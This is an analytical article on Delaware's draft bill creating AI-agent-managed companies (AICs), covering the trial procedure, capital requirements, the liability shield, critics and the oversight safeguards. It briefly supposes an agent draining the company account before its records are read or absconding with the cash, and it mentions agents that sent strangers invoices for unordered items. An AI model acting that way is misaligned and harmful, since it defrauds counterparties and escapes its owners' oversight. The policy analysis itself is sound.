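Delaware wants to test AI-run companies under supervision. The state matters because 68% of Fortune 500 companies were incorporated there in 2022, according to Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026). After a resolution by the state legislature, Delaware's AI commission set up a subcommittee to work on a trial of AI agents in corporate governance, according to the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2025). The resulting draft bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is dated 2 June 2026 and would create the artificial intelligence company,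 or AIC.

*Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) brought the proposal to national attention in July. John Nay founded Norm Ai, which encodes laws and regulations into AI systems and leads the private side of the project.

An AIC would have one manager, an AI agent, and one member, who owns it. The agent would run the business without routine human supervision and record each of its actions. It could sign contracts, buy and sell property and take on debts, but only for a purpose stated in the company's papers. The company could not engage in banking. Under the draft, only the member could start a case to enforce the company's rights, although news reports often say the agent could file lawsuits.

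The trial would work as follows:

1. A Delaware company applies. It describes its plan and the risks, proves that it has enough capital and swears that it can shut the agent down.
2. A committee decides, normally within 30 days. Its members include the secretary of state, the attorney general, the chief justice, lawyers and AI specialists.
3. The applicant forms the AIC, becomes its member and pays in the capital.
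4. Before the AIC deals with anyone, it discloses who is behind it, that the state does not endorse it, when the test will end and where to complain.
5. The test ends within 24 months.

The whole programme would last 30 months, so only companies that registered in the first six months could run a full-length test.

The member doesn't have to be human. The trial accepts applications only from companies and similar bodies, although most descriptions of the proposal mention a person as a possible member. The applicant must name a human contact, and the AIC must have a person on file who can act for the member.

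The draft blocks Bayern's method. An AIC without a member is dissolved, and the operating agreement cannot change this. One AIC also cannot own another. The same problem could still arise if an AIC's member were an ordinary LLC whose own members had left. During the trial, the committee could refuse such an applicant.

### Who could stop the agent, and how fast

The member could read every record, change the agent's training and close the company at any time. The agent could decide to pay out profits, but only to the member. The secretary of state could immediately suspend a test on reasonable suspicion of a violation or harm, and creditors or the attorney general could ask a court to dissolve the company.

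On paper, then, the AI could direct almost no money. But the draft gives the member no express power to veto individual payments, and an agent that works without routine supervision could empty the account before anyone read its records. Closing the company afterward would not recover the money.

The capital rules make this worse in one respect. Each AIC must always satisfy

total assets > total liabilities + M

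cash and short-term securities ≥ M

where M is a minimum that the secretary of state sets. If M were $100,000 (an invented figure) and the company owed $40,000, it would need more than $140,000 in assets, including at least $100,000 in cash or similar securities. Bank balances with restrictions on them don't count as cash. The rule makes sure that creditors find money in the company, but it also puts $100,000 within the agent's reach. Requiring part of it to sit in an account that the agent could not touch would protect creditors better.

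### How much protection the owner would get

The main attraction for applicants is the liability shield. Spotlight Delaware reports that the bill's principal drafter, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, compares it to the protection any LLC gives its owners. If the AIC had enough capital when the agent acted, its member would not be liable merely because the agent was working on the member's behalf. The shield would not protect a member who used the company to commit fraud or wilfully break the law, or who allowed business outside the stated purpose that the member knew or should have known about.

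Many legal claims depend on what someone knew or intended, which would pose a problem for courts in cases involving any AI. The draft addresses this by presuming that the company knows whatever its agent knows or can work out, and that the agent intended its actions and their foreseeable consequences. If an AIC sent strangers invoices for things they had not ordered, as Quinn did, it could not easily argue that nobody meant to mislead them.

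Ann Lipton, a law professor, doubts that the shield would work, according to Jenkins (2026). The draft's own wording supplies one reason. Suppose that an AIC with $150,000 in assets and $40,000 in debts, and the same M of $100,000, causes $2 million of damage. It had enough capital at the time, so the shield applies. But the new claim raises its liabilities to $2.04 million, and the member has a continuing duty to keep the company adequately capitalised, which creditors can enforce. Read literally, the member would have to pay in

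$2,040,000 + $100,000 − $150,000 = $1,990,000

which is nearly the whole claim. A court might read the duty more narrowly, because otherwise the shield would protect almost nobody. The legislature would do better to settle the point before anyone relies on it.

Insurance would be optional. The D&O Diary's *Brave New World* describes the AIC as an entirely new challenge for insurers that cover directors and officers. They would have to price the risk of mistakes by a manager with hardly any track record, and the results from San Francisco and Stockholm are not encouraging.

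### A party to sue, or a way to avoid being sued

Supporters argue that AI agents are already doing business and that victims need someone to hold responsible. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee, told a meeting in June that no party is clearly accountable when an agent's transaction goes wrong, and that ordinary people on the other side bear the risk. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez want to give the law "a defined target". Technical.ly made a similar case for AI-run LLCs, which courts could order to pay damages or stop what they were doing.

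The argument is strongest when it is hard to tell which AI did something. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent in 2030 that makes seventeen copies of itself and calls on other companies' agents to speed up a home internet connection. If something went wrong, the customer would have trouble identifying which agent was responsible. A company gives a shifting group of agents one name, one account and one address. The paper also predicts that such entities will respond rationally to liability. That seems plausible for an agent that needs money for its business, but less so for one about to take the cash and abandon the company.

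But in most of the experiments so far, there was someone to sue. Andon Labs signed the leases in San Francisco and Stockholm, and Bottleneck Labs ran the agents that sent the invoices. An AIC could leave a victim with a claim against a small company instead of a larger one. WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’* reports that David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, calls the idea "a solution in search of a problem" and worries about "outsourcing liability". Patibanda-Sanchez replies that the aim is to define who is liable.

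An AIC would offer victims more money and better records than an ordinary LLC, which usually has no minimum capital, but it might offer much less than a direct claim against whoever set the agent to work. The size of M, which the draft leaves blank, therefore matters a great deal.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez also warn, less convincingly, that without a legal home, AI businesses will move abroad or to anonymous networks. The companies that apply will be those willing to register, keep records and accept audits, while anyone who wants to hide can keep using an ordinary LLC or a wallet.

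Other critics fear that AI could put assets beyond human control. Jenkins asks why anyone would want a company that protects the owners of Skynet, the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films. The draft is better than that comparison suggests, since it requires a member who can close the company. The greater danger is that owners who can lose only the capital they put in will have less reason to watch an agent than if they were fully liable for its mistakes.

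Christopher Bruner, a business law professor at the University of Georgia, told WHYY that there is no overall plan for dealing with the harm such companies could do, and that little is known about whom the state would admit. Much of this could stay unknown, because applicants' records would be confidential and nobody could appeal the committee's decisions in court. Stan (2026) points out in *Delaware AIC* that the proposal's two public authors are the official who would run the programme and the founder of the company that is building it. The state declined to tell WHYY whether it was paying Norm Ai.

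In October, James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, demanded documents from Delaware's governor. He fears the AIC could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless acts, according to WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency*.

Delaware also has the kind of financial interest LoPucki described. Spotlight Delaware reports that more than two million companies bring the state over $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez has called a new type of company a huge potential benefit. At the proposed tax of $1,000 a year, 20,000 AICs would add only about 1% to that income. A small trial would earn very little, so the money gives Delaware a reason to make the new form permanent and popular.

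At the end of November 2026 the bill was still pending, with the legislature due to return in January 2027. The bill needs votes from three-fifths of the members of each house because it imposes a tax. If it passes, the law will expire after three years unless the legislature extends it.

Patibanda-Sanchez hopes to move AICs into Delaware's permanent law if the trial goes well. The requirements for a member, capital and records are in the part of the draft that creates the new type of company. But the duty to warn customers, the requirement to swear that the agent can be shut down and the secretary of state's power of immediate suspension are in the rules for the trial. Unless legislators wrote these safeguards into the permanent law too, they would no longer apply once AICs became available to everyone.
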